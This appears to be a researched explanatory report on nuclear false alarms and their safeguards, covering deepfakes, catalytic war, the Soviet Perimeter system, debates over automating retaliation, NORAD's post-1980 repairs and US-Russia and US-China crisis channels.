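People have already tried to pass off forgeries as real. Coda Story describes a fake video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, declared that the war with Russia was over. The Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes and nuclear weapons* discusses how somebody faked the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to try to get information from his counterparts. That attempt doesn't show that anyone was fooled, though the Lowy Institute treats it as evidence of how convincing such fakes have become. The drill in Hawaii,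 which used only an ordinary recording, is better evidence that a voice can mislead a trained officer.

*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025), an article in Foreign Affairs, applies this concern to nuclear weapons. It argues, according to Detector Media's summary in *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat*, that convincing fakes and automated early-warning systems could together cause fatal mistakes when leaders have little time to decide. The article therefore calls for humans to keep control of early warning.

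A deepfake of the president could not by itself launch American missiles, because the order has to contain the right codes. It also couldn't produce the infrared plume or radar echo that early-warning systems detect. The more serious danger is that it could make leaders expect an attack, and so more willing to believe a false alarm.

In the earlier illustrative example, an alarm confirmed by two independent sensors had a 9% chance of being real in ordinary times, and a 91% chance if leaders rightly expected an attack within the year. If a fake recording convinced leaders in ordinary times to expect an attack, they would put the chance at 91% when it was still 9%.

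According to Blair's account of NORAD's procedures, high confidence required two positive signs, and a forgery that passed as intelligence could have supplied one of them.

This probably wouldn't be easy, because intelligence agencies don't rely on a single video, and the fake would have to coincide with a false alarm or a crisis. But exposing a fake often takes longer than leaders would have to respond to a missile. The hoax in South Korea was debunked within an hour, which is quick for a hoax, but an hour is twice the flight time of a long-range missile.

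Dumbacher also claims that the potential for accidents is as high as it was during the Cold War. This claim is hard to test because NORAD has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. None of the deepfakes described here is known to have deceived anyone responsible for nuclear weapons.

The closest real case may be Russia's campaign in October 2022 to persuade other governments that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. In an article summarized by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Polina Sinovets argues that Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation in this campaign and that it risked a war between NATO and Russia. But Russian ministers also made the claim through ordinary diplomatic channels, so deepfakes were hardly essential. Western governments rejected the claim, and international inspectors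 who visited the sites in Ukraine found no evidence for it.

In the same issue, Herbert Lin describes three hypothetical ways AI could contribute to escalation by contaminating intelligence and confusing the signals that nuclear states send each other. Mishra, of the European Leadership Network, also worries about these signals. To calm a crisis, a leader has to make statements the other side believes, and convincing fakes could make that harder even if everyone knows fakes exist. The Lowy Institute points to the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, in which AI-generated half-truths circulated while the two nuclear-armed countries were attacking each other.

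### Could a third party start the war?

A nuclear power has little reason to convince its rival that it has launched an attack, because the rival might retaliate. A third party that wanted both countries to suffer would have a stronger motive. Strategists call a war that a third party starts in this way "catalytic".

According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, a third party could in theory use AI-assisted cyber attacks against early-warning satellites and radars without owning or having physical access to a nuclear weapon. It could also stage a real attack and leave false evidence that somebody else was responsible.

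For this to work, the false evidence has to reach people who can act on it and fit what they already fear, and they have to act before anyone discovers the deception. A government that received such evidence could call the country it suspected, but a denial would prove little by itself because a real attacker would deny it too. The government would learn more by checking things the third party couldn't control, such as whether other sensors had detected missiles or whether any had landed.

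The main difficulty for a third party trying to start a nuclear war is deceiving a nuclear state's warning system. The countries most capable of this are probably other nuclear states, which would also have a lot to lose from the war. A smaller group might find it easier to spread false reports during an existing crisis. No third party has been publicly confirmed to have used false warning data to try to start a nuclear war.

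### How much comfort is there in the lack of a known forgery?

Nobody has caused a nuclear attack with a forged launch order. It is much less clear whether anyone has tried, or whether a crew ever accepted a false order before somebody stopped it. Governments would have strong reasons to keep either event secret.

Even if every attempted forgery had failed, that record would be hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, 300 failures would give 95% confidence that the chance of success per attempt is below about 1%. With only three failures, the same confidence would be possible only for a limit of about 63%. If nobody has ever tried, the lack of successful forgeries gives no information about the strength of the safeguards.

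Official reviews give some reason for concern. Blair wrote that a Pentagon review in the 1990s had found a weakness that might have let outsiders transmit launch orders to American submarines. The Navy reportedly changed its procedures so that crews would verify an unexpected order through a second source. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that most nuclear command systems had not been fully assessed against the most capable cyber attackers. In 2018 GAO reported that Pentagon testers had routinely found serious vulnerabilities in weapons under development. Its findings covered weapons in general and did not show that anyone could forge a nuclear order.

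The system is hard to assess completely because of its size. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* counts more than 100 separate nuclear command systems in the US Air Force alone, and many other networks that are or could be connected to them.

AI systems became more capable of carrying out cyber attacks in 2026, so attackers may have better tools. Outsiders can't examine the protections on nuclear networks, so it's unclear whether attackers could break in. An intruder who did wouldn't necessarily obtain the codes for a launch order, but might not need them to alter or block a warning.

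## How could a false alarm lead to war?

A false alarm could lead to war if leaders believed it and launched missiles before anyone disproved it. It could also prompt precautions that frightened the other side into raising its own alert level, which would make the alarm look real. And if a country had automated its response, the system might carry it out before anyone could stop it.

### Launching before anyone disproves the alarm

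In the United States, several people would have to make mistakes before a false alarm caused a launch. Officers at the command posts would have to miss the error, and NORAD's commander would have to judge that an attack was possible. The president would then have to believe the warning and decide that waiting was worse than launching. Nobody can recall a missile in flight, so discovering the error after launch would not stop the strike.

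Officers therefore have to find the error before leaders decide what to do. In November 1979, they took nearly six minutes to dismiss the simulated attack. In Blair's schedule, officials alert the president four to nine minutes after a launch, so an alarm that takes six minutes to resolve could reach the president before officers dismiss it. The 1979 alarm probably didn't because officers had noticed anomalies within the first minute.

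A Soviet alarm lasted until much closer to the supposed impact. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar unit in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how the system worked, without telling his superiors. According to Podvig, the training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command center, including the General Staff. The early-warning army canceled it about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed. In Blair's schedule for an American launch, the Pentagon has already transmitted the launch order by that point.

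The Soviet alarm didn't start the launch procedure. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), the Soviet rule was to wait for nuclear explosions before launching. Its account is based on notes by Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the commission overseeing the arms industry. Khromov distinguished between launching on a warning alone and launching after the first explosions, while the attack continued. Other writers often call both "launch on warning", which makes Soviet plans look more dangerous than they were.

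Soviet planners thought they could wait and still retaliate. One document that Podvig cites assumed that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

Russia's current practice is less clear. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use after "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig reads this as clearly allowing a launch on warning alone, but adds that the aim may be to keep an attacker guessing. Russian radars still give leaders little time to decide, so the original reason for waiting remains.

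### When one side's precautions alarm the other

Suppose a false alarm leads American commanders to start bomber engines and launch command aircraft. Soviet intelligence detects the activity but doesn't know about the false alarm. Soviet commanders fear an attack and raise their own alert level. The Americans detect this and conclude that the original warning was right.

That conclusion would be a mistake because the Soviet alert isn't independent evidence. Suppose the odds that the first alarm is real are 1 to 10,000, and that the Soviet Union would certainly raise its alert before attacking. If American officers think it would raise its alert 1 time in 1,000 when not planning to attack, seeing the alert raises their odds to 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. But if Soviet forces raise their alert half the time they see American bombers start their engines, the correct odds are 1 to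 5,000.

The economist Thomas Schelling called the underlying problem the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). His example was a homeowner with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he believes the other is frightened enough to shoot first.

A simple model shows when such fears grow. Suppose the Soviet Union responds to each unit of American alert with s units of its own, and the United States responds to each Soviet unit with r units. One round of responses multiplies the American alert by r × s. If this product is below 1, each response is smaller than the last, and an initial American alert of size a eventually adds up to:

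total American alert = a / (1 − r × s)

If both countries respond at half strength, the product is 0.25 and the total is only a third larger than the initial alert. At 0.9 each, the total is about five times the initial alert. At 1.2 each, the product is 1.44 and the responses keep growing. By the fifth round, the American response is six times the initial alert.

The product of the two countries' responses matters more than either response alone, so one country can overreact without causing a spiral if the other is calm enough. After officers discover the original error, the alerts fade if the product is below 1 but can continue if it is above 1, because each country is now responding to the other's forces.

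Real alerts come in a few large steps, so the other side may not notice a small precaution or decide it needs no response. Starting bomber engines for a few minutes is easier to miss than launching an airborne command post. Hart and Goldwater defended the engine starts as a prudent way to protect the bombers, and pointed out that senior leaders would have to take many more steps before sending them to attack. But a foreign observer might have seen only that the bombers were ready to leave.

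Soviet bombers didn't stand on alert with nuclear weapons, and Soviet leaders, who planned to absorb an attack, had less reason to respond quickly. Soviet officers were also willing to ignore a suspicious order. In the mid-1970s, Podvig writes, a malfunction sent about 30 command centers of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. If all of them had obeyed, American intelligence might have seen much of the Soviet missile force prepare for war with no obvious explanation.

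The evidence of one side reacting to the other is better for 1983. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites a US intelligence review which found that the Soviet Union had raised the readiness of nuclear forces in response to Able Archer, a NATO nuclear exercise. NATO didn't raise its own alert level in return, so the escalation stopped there.

### Brezhnev's complaint to Carter

Five days after the November 1979 false alarm, the Soviet ambassador in Washington delivered a secret message from Leonid Brezhnev to President Carter. Brezhnev called the false alert "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wrote that there should be no errors in such matters. According to the National Security Archive, he was especially worried by press reports that nobody had informed top American leaders during the alarm.

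The Pentagon and Brzezinski took charge of the reply, which described Brezhnev's message as "inaccurate and unacceptable" and firmly stated that American forces were under reliable control. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, considered this gratuitously insulting. He thought the United States could hardly blame the Soviet Union for worrying, since false alarms were not rare and American officials were complacent about them. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had approved the harsh version by accident. He reportedly disliked it, but he didn't want to reopen the matter.

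A State Department official below the rank of assistant secretary delivered the reply on 4 December, 20 days after Brezhnev's message. The Soviet embassy answered on 19 December that Brezhnev had written out of "profound and natural concern", not to start an argument.

The exchange shows that Soviet leaders objected to the alarm, but not that their forces reacted to it. American newspapers had reported the alarm three days before Brezhnev wrote, and the Archive doesn't know whether Soviet intelligence had already detected it. Diplomacy this slow couldn't have calmed a crisis that lasted minutes.

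After the June 1980 alarms, reporters asked Pentagon officials whether another one could set off a "chain reaction" if Soviet duty officers saw the American alert on their own warning systems. One unnamed official wouldn't rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviet Union had a system as secure as the American one, with the same safeguards. The Archive notes that Brown's report to Carter didn't address this problem. When the Soviet ambassador asked about the alarms that month, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie replied that human judgment would prevent a war.

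The official was relying on safeguards he couldn't inspect. The Soviet rule about waiting for explosions would have been reassuring, but Podvig found that the Soviet Union had never tried to explain its procedures to the United States.

### How automatic was Perimeter?

Perimeter, also known as "Dead Hand", is the closest known example of an automated nuclear response. Soviet leaders who feared an attack could issue a preliminary command authorizing a reserve command post to order a launch under certain conditions. Schwartz and Horowitz write that the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. It also checked whether it could still contact the leadership. According to Podvig, the reserve post had to establish that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

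Perimeter still needed officers in the bunker to launch the command rockets. There were three, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019). The rockets would bypass every headquarters between the bunker and the missile silos.

Nobody outside Russia knows how much freedom the officers had to refuse. Podvig found documents from the 1980s that discuss a fully automatic mode. Leaders would have warned the enemy, then switched it on during a dangerous period. The idea didn't win enough support, and the system never operated that way. Somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before a launch.

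A false missile warning could have led Soviet leaders to activate Perimeter, but it couldn't have met the remaining conditions. RAND nevertheless considers the system falsely indicating an attack to be one of three main ways an unintended nuclear war could begin. A large earthquake, for example, might both disturb the seismic sensors and cut communications. It wouldn't normally produce radiation, which is a good reason to require several kinds of evidence. The officers would have difficulty resolving conflicting evidence, because one condition for acting is that they have lost contact with their superiors.

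Perimeter may also have made a launch on a false warning less likely. Leaders who trusted it to retaliate if they were killed had less reason to launch before the first explosion. This benefit depended on the system staying inactive unless a real attack had destroyed the leadership.

Russia's Perimeter system may still exist. The blog Russian Defense Policy, in *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, translates an Interfax report that the system has been modernized. The report appeared with an interview with Viktor Yesin, a retired missile-forces general. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Delegating Destruction* that the United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but Russia hasn't.

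### The case for automating retaliation

Some American analysts want a similar system. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue that new Russian and Chinese weapons, such as hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles, are reducing the time American leaders have to detect and respond to an attack. An attacker might then hope to destroy the command system before the president could act. Lowther and McGiffin suggest that deterrence may require an automated response system based on artificial intelligence. Five years later, in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published by War on the Rocks, they gave China's growing arsenal and Russia's nuclear threats as further reasons.

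Their argument has some force. An enemy has less to gain from trying to kill the president if it knows that retaliation will follow anyway. Schelling made a related argument about an imaginary "little black box" that would respond automatically. War on the Rocks quotes him as reasoning that the more automatic the response, the less incentive an enemy has to test a country's intentions.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that an American "dead hand", an automated system for nuclear retaliation, should remain a "dead issue". Tom Nichols, a professor at the US Naval War College, objected that removing people from the launch decision could lead to an accidental launch.

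The main weakness of the proposal to automate retaliation is that retaliation can be certain without being fast, since submarines at sea can wait until nobody doubts that an attack happened. Shorter warning times make automation more tempting but also more dangerous, because they leave less time to discover a false alarm. Horowitz (2026) expects countries to be less likely to automate in dangerous ways if they are confident their forces can survive a first strike.

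Automation would also speed up any exchange of alerts. If the product in the earlier model is 1.5, alerts double in less than two rounds. Officials would have well over an hour to intervene before then if they needed an hour for each round, but less than two minutes if computers responded to each other every minute.

### Would an automated threat work?

A country might also automate its weapons to make its threats more believable. Carrying out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power would usually be suicidal, so the other side may expect a leader to back down. A computer won't back down unless its designers programmed it to. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and one throws the steering wheel out the window.

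Three survey experiments in Britain tested the idea. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read a version of his threat to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. In some versions Putin kept control of the decision, and in others an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. The table shows the difference automation made.

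| Participants | Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No clear difference | About 9 points lower | No clear difference |

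In the first experiment, the text said that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence from the later experiments because a real system might have an override. Removing it made the two threats more alike, so a difference was harder to find.

The politicians were less willing to defy the automated threat, although they didn't think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimates, or may have thought an automated system would make backing down easier to justify to voters. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

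The participants also had one advantage over real leaders, because they read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and that the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a real government would struggle to prove this and might bluff. They call the effects meaningful but modest and oppose building such a system.

The experiments measured how people respond to a threat and did not test how often an automated system would make mistakes. But the system in the scenario would have to distinguish NATO missiles and strike aircraft from everything else flying near a war. One false detection would be enough to launch a nuclear weapon, even if the people being threatened had already given in.

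### How close did the past alarms come?

A false alarm can come close to causing a war because few checks remain to stop it, or because the remaining checks are likely to fail. People who disagree about how close the alarms of 1979 and 1980 came to causing a war often mean different things by "close".

Brown told Carter that there was "no chance" of the military taking irreversible action on ambiguous computer information, and that the precautions were far milder than the airborne bomber patrols of 15 to 20 years earlier. The comparison is fair for the forces involved, but a sudden change in readiness may worry an adversary more than a routine patrol. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war, and stressed that nobody had ever convened a Missile Attack Conference.

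This is strong evidence that many steps remained, but weaker evidence about how reliable they were. Marsh's figures include six Threat Assessment Conferences, all held before the senators wrote, and none led to a Missile Attack Conference. If each had the same independent chance of leading to one, this record would rule out only a chance above about 39%, with 95% confidence. The true chance was probably much lower, because officers had good reasons to dismiss these alarms, but six cases are too few to show that.

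Blair was more worried about plans to launch under attack. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that these plans weakened older safeguards, such as waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred. His evidence shows that a president could have faced a decision within minutes, but not that any president would have chosen to launch. Sagan adds that the same alarms might have been more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

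The sceptics have the better evidence on Soviet alarms, including Petrov's, because of the Soviet rule about waiting for explosions. That rule is no reason to worry less about American alarms.

In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, the defense consultant Peter Huessy calls claims of American near misses "greatly exaggerated". He relies on Hart and Goldwater's findings and on nearly 40 years of conversations, saying nobody he spoke to knew of a conference that had asked a president to consider using nuclear weapons. The senators' report can't cover anything after 1980, and the conversations are hard to check. Huessy was also defending land-based missiles against critics who cited the false alarms as a reason to scrap them, so both sides had a stake in how dangerous the alarms looked.

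Huessy's stronger argument is that the United States doesn't rely on launching under attack and would, in almost any conceivable case, absorb the attack before deciding how to respond. He makes an exception for a massive missile attack on the American homeland and its land-based missiles, which he considers very unlikely. But the screens showed a massive attack in November 1979 and again in June 1980. His evidence about policy can't establish what a president would have done if those warnings had reached the White House and seemed real.

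## What checks were added, and did they work?

Officers dismissed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 before any president had to decide how to respond. They relied mostly on existing checks, above all the direct feeds from the sensors. NORAD then added checks against the particular faults that had produced the false warnings. Since 1971, diplomats had also been working on how the two governments could explain such events to each other.

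### NORAD's repairs

The simulated attack of November 1979 came from a software test on the live warning system. NORAD responded by building a separate test site in Colorado Springs, outside Cheyenne Mountain, for $16 million. Its computers could do the same work as the 427M system, so programmers could test new software, and deliberately overload it, away from the live system. GAO concluded in 1981 that this type of false alert should not happen again.

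Tests that need the real equipment can't be moved to a test site. A test site therefore probably wouldn't have prevented either of the March 1980 alarms, which came from tests of a new radar and a satellite link.

NORAD constantly sent a message to check its lines, using the same format as an attack warning. In June 1980, a faulty chip put missile counts into this message. NORAD replaced it with a standard communications test message, so the same fault should send the other command posts a garbled test instead of a count of missiles. This was probably the best of the repairs, because it works even if nobody detects the fault. But a fault could still change the numbers in a real warning.

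NORAD added software that followed each outgoing message through every stage of its preparation to make sure the final version matched the original data. This can catch errors that arise while a message is being prepared, but not data that is false from the start, so it would have passed the simulated attack of 1979 as correct.

NORAD's staff also couldn't see what their computers sent to the other command posts. They now had a display of the outgoing messages, and NORAD's commander had to release every warning. The display should make a disagreement like the one in June 1980 much quicker to explain. The commander's approval is a weaker check on sensor errors, because the commander relies on the same sensor data as everyone else at NORAD and has very little time.

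### What GAO found in 1981 and 1985

GAO considered the computer failures of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable. But it thought the sensors could report false launches again, because nobody can build a system that covers every exception.

GAO also found deeper problems with the 427M system. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered NORAD to use standard military computers. These couldn't handle the workload, so NORAD had to postpone 49 missile-warning requirements. Eight contractors and four Air Force contracting offices, only one of them at NORAD, shared the work. In September 1980, the Air Force's inspector general confirmed that the project was $80 million to $100 million over budget and more than three years late. He classed it as a failure, along with the "Fuzzy-7" radars, the type used at Mount Hebo.

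Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (Bowsher, 1985) that NORAD had dealt with the faults behind the 1979 and 1980 alarms, but that "false events have not stopped". In his public testimony, he didn't say how many there had been or how serious they were. He put the cost of the repairs at over $16 million, nearly all of which must have paid for the test site, since the replacement chip cost 46 cents.

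By then, NORAD had also added a backup system with fewer capabilities that could bypass 427M entirely, so a failure in the communications segment would no longer stop all warnings. Engineers were due to finish an uninterruptible power supply in November 1985. Without one, a power cut could shut down the warning computers for five or six minutes, up to a fifth of a long-range missile's flight time.

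NORAD was still using the old computers. The Joint Chiefs had stopped requiring it to use the standard models in August 1981, and in 1982 the Pentagon promised replacements by 1987. By 1985 the Pentagon expected them in 1992 at the earliest.

Bowsher also warned that NORAD and the other three command posts processed data differently, so they could reach different assessments from the same readings. The Air Force had recognized this in 1980 but had resolved only about half of the differences. Some variety is useful, because an error in a shared program would appear at every post. However, disagreement between the displays was one of the clues that helped officers recognize the false warning in June 1980. If the displays could also disagree about real missiles, disagreement would be much weaker evidence of a false alarm.

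### A second viewing angle for Soviet satellites

Clouds reflecting sunlight straight into a satellite's sensors probably caused the Soviet false alarm of September 1983. According to Forden and colleagues, the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a backup satellite over the eastern Atlantic the following year. It was in geostationary orbit, so it stayed above the same point on the equator.

A cloud that acts as a mirror sends most of the light in one direction, so if two satellites view the same missile field from very different angles, the reflection should miss at least one of them. Engineers also changed the system's hardware and software to filter out such reflections.

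This check works well against reflected sunlight, but both satellites still detect infrared, so a hot source visible from both angles could mislead both. The check also requires two working satellites. *Early warning*, an archive on Podvig's blog Russian strategic nuclear forces, records that Russia lost its only geostationary warning satellite in June 2014 and had lost all its warning satellites by February 2015. Russia launched the first of a new type in November 2015.

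### Why infrared and radar seldom fail together

Dual phenomenology is useful because different things mislead infrared and radar sensors. An infrared satellite passively detects heat, so another bright source can fool it. Hayes quotes STRATCOM's 2011 instruction, which lists the aurora and solar glare among the background noise. Radar can help rule out sunlight on a cloud, which doesn't produce a missile's echo, and infrared can help rule out the moon or cold space debris, which don't have a missile's hot plume.

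The sensors also detect different parts of a missile's flight, so two unrelated errors could look like one attack only if they occurred at the right times and indicated roughly the same path.

Even when both sensors are right, their agreement confirms only that a rocket is flying, not that it is a weapon or that anyone intends an attack.

The main drawback is the delay. In Blair's schedule, the wait for ground radars to confirm a satellite's report is 9 to 14 minutes, up to nearly half the missile's flight time. Coastal radars can detect a submarine's missile sooner, but it also takes less time to arrive.

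Leaders who act on satellite warnings alone save the minutes they would spend waiting for radar, but they give up their best chance of discovering a false alarm. A radar that detects nothing is evidence that no missiles are coming. That evidence could have settled the 1983 alarm if Petrov's superiors had still been in doubt.

A country can also lose one type of sensor unintentionally. Russia had only radars for at least nine months in 2015. By January 2024 it had four working satellites of the new type, but in December 2025 the website *Russian strategic nuclear forces* described the satellite part of the system as "not in good shape", then suggested days later that the satellites might still be working.

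Podvig argued in an earlier study that the decline of Russia's warning system was less dangerous than it looked. The Soviet Union never had a system that could detect every possible launch, so its military gave early warning only a limited role in nuclear operations. That is reassuring if Russia still plans to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating, but having only radar would be much more dangerous if it would now launch on warning.

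American coverage isn't complete either. The 2011 instruction gives a type of sensor the best rating, "green", if it covers at least 75% of the threat area, so up to a quarter of the area may have no coverage from that type.

### Hypersonic weapons and attacks on satellites

A hypersonic glider rides into the upper atmosphere on a rocket, then separates and flies towards its target at more than five times the speed of sound. Infrared satellites should still detect the rocket, but ground radars will detect the glider later than they would a ballistic warhead, because it flies much lower and stays hidden behind the Earth's curve for longer.

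If R is the Earth's radius (about 6,371 km) and h is the object's height, a radar at sea level can first detect it at a ground distance of:

d = R × arccos(R / (R + h))

with the angle in radians. A warhead 1,200 km up comes over the horizon about 3,600 km away. A glider at 50 km doesn't appear until it is about 800 km away, and at 5 km per second it would cover that distance in less than three minutes.

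These heights and speeds are only illustrative, but they show why radar confirmation could come too late to be useful. Gliders also make the lack of a radar track weaker evidence of a false alarm. Fifteen minutes after a satellite reports a launch, radars that cover the right area should have detected ballistic missiles, but gliders could still be below the horizon.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Hypersonic Missiles' Greatest Strength Also Makes Them Vulnerable* reports that the US military is spending billions of dollars on satellites to warn of and track hypersonic missiles. Aerospace America explains that the current Space-Based Infrared System mainly detects launches and wasn't meant to follow missiles afterwards. The new tracking satellites would help fill this gap, but they also use infrared, so some of the same causes could mislead both types of satellite. Agreement between them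 would therefore be weaker confirmation than agreement between a satellite and a radar.

An enemy could also attack the satellites, a threat that has worried American officials for decades. After President Carter visited the NMCC, Odom noted in *Items of Interest from the NMCC Visit* (1978) that Carter seemed not to have known about some vulnerabilities of the warning satellites, and connected the issue with Soviet laser research.

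Losing the satellites would remove the earliest warning and leave radar with no satellite warning to confirm. According to Blair, NORAD might also take an outage during a crisis as a sign of attack. A broken satellite could therefore remove a check and make leaders more willing to believe the next alarm.

### Human judgment and reversible precautions

When NORAD's staff and commander judge a warning, they can consider information that the software ignores, such as a scheduled test or an implausibly small attack. But they may confuse confidence in the equipment with confidence in the report, as NORAD's assurances during the Mount Hebo alarm suggest.

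Crews who report shorter-range missiles have a simpler check. In peacetime, the 2011 instruction requires an operator to take two separate actions, such as pressing the button twice, to release a warning. Hayes points out that this is not a two-person rule. It can stop an accidental release, but it does little to stop an operator acting on a mistaken belief, as happened in the Hawaii alert.

Site commanders may drop the second action during a crisis or war, which saves time but removes the check when a false report could do the most harm. The instruction is more useful after a mistake has happened, because it requires crews to cancel a false report immediately and lets them shut off their outgoing messages if a fault keeps producing errors, as one did in June 1980.

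The series of conference calls lets officers examine most alarms before they reach the president. Each call adds more senior people, but not necessarily any new evidence. After taking part in a simulated missile attack called Ivory Item, Carter thought there were too many people on the line. His deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, told the National Security Archive that there were over 20 and that Carter had no idea who most of them were. On a call that large, people may easily assume that someone else has checked the data.

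Reversible precautions, such as starting bomber engines, limit the harm if every earlier check fails. They let officers protect their forces before confirming an attack, but they don't make false alarms less frequent and may still frighten a foreign government.

### Messages between Washington and Moscow

On 30 September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to tell the other immediately if an accident might set off a nuclear weapon, or if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference, when such an event could create a risk of war.

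In an emergency, the American and Soviet leaders would normally use the hotline, which in the 1970s was a set of teletype circuits. The Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis*, a secret memo from about 1977, estimated that a message of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes. Translating an incoming Soviet message had taken about ten minutes. A question and its answer could therefore take half of a long-range missile's flight time, even if the other leader replied instantly.

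A secret protocol, signed in September 1976 and effective from 30 March 1977, was meant to save time. Both governments kept the full text of six messages, so the sender had to transmit only a code word and a number.

| Short message | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accident or unauthorized act may have set off a nuclear weapon |
| ATOM 222 | Our warning systems have detected unidentified objects; please explain |
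| ATOM 333 | Something has interfered with our warning systems or their communications; please explain |
| ATOM 444 | A failed launch without a nuclear weapon may have left our territory |
| ATOM 555 | There has been an unexplained nuclear incident; please clarify your actions |
| ATOM 666 | There has been an unexplained nuclear incident; here is an explanation of our actions |

The protocol required a country asked for clarification to send any relevant information urgently. The protocol may have remained entirely secret until the Carter presidential library released it in 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

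None of the six messages quite fits the computer alarms of 1979 and 1980. No sensor had detected an unidentified object, and there had been no nuclear incident. The United States would have needed to tell the Soviet Union that an American computer had failed and that the aircraft were taking off only as a precaution. ATOM 666 comes closest, but its text could itself have alarmed the Soviet Union. The recipient also can't tell from a message alone whether the sender is telling the truth.

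### Sharing information before an alarm

To prevent confusion, the 1988 launch-notification agreement requires each country to give at least 24 hours' notice before it launches a long-range or submarine-based ballistic missile. The notice must include the planned date, launch area and impact area. Advance notice of the Soviet exercise in March 1980 might have made the American officers' Threat Assessment Conference unnecessary.

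The agreement doesn't cover research rockets launched by other countries, such as the Norwegian rocket that set off a Russian alarm in 1995. Norway had sent notice of that launch, but it most likely never reached the Russian radar crew, and the same failure could happen under any notification system.

A joint warning center would have gone further by letting American and Russian officers compare launch data in the same building. On 4 June 2000, the two presidents signed an agreement to create one in Moscow, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Global Security Implications of Joint Missile Surveillance*. It could have been especially useful in 2015, when Russia had no warning satellites. Each country would still have controlled the data it supplied, so the shared data might have been less convincing during a serious crisis.

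It never opened. In a Fox News (2015) story, apparently written in about 2001, a Pentagon official blamed the delay on Russia's demands that the United States pay tax on the equipment it brought in and accept liability for the construction work.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would create a communication channel for incidents involving "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese version, which describes the same channel but calls the technology AI.

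An earlier attempt had failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation at 2024 talks in Switzerland dismissed American worries about runaway AI and turned the discussion to export controls. Officials revived the idea in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

The difficult details were still unsettled after the announcement. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. The channel would probably also need dedicated technical staff. Before the November talks in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to establish the channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. On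 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described it as a proposal.

The channel may not cover a false missile alarm, even once it is working. An AI system that misread sensor data might count as an AI incident, but a faulty chip or sunlight on clouds presumably wouldn't. Officers might also need hours to find out which kind of fault caused the alarm.

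### Which agreements are in force?

| Arrangement | Status as of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1971 accidents agreement | Probably in force; it has no end date, and neither side seems to have withdrawn |
| 1976 message protocol | Probably in force, because it lasts as long as the 1971 agreement |
| 1988 launch-notification agreement | Probably in force; Russia said in 2023 that it would keep sending the notices |
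| US-Russian joint warning center | Never opened |
| US-China AI-incident channel | Announced, but not known to be operating |

An agreement can remain in force while the countries involved share less information overall. New START limited the nuclear forces of the United States and Russia and required them to exchange many other notifications. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, and it expired in February 2026. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated it for the United States, told Time that her country doesn't depend on notifications alone to follow Russia's forces, but that "we have lost something there".

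### Does adding checks make the system safer?

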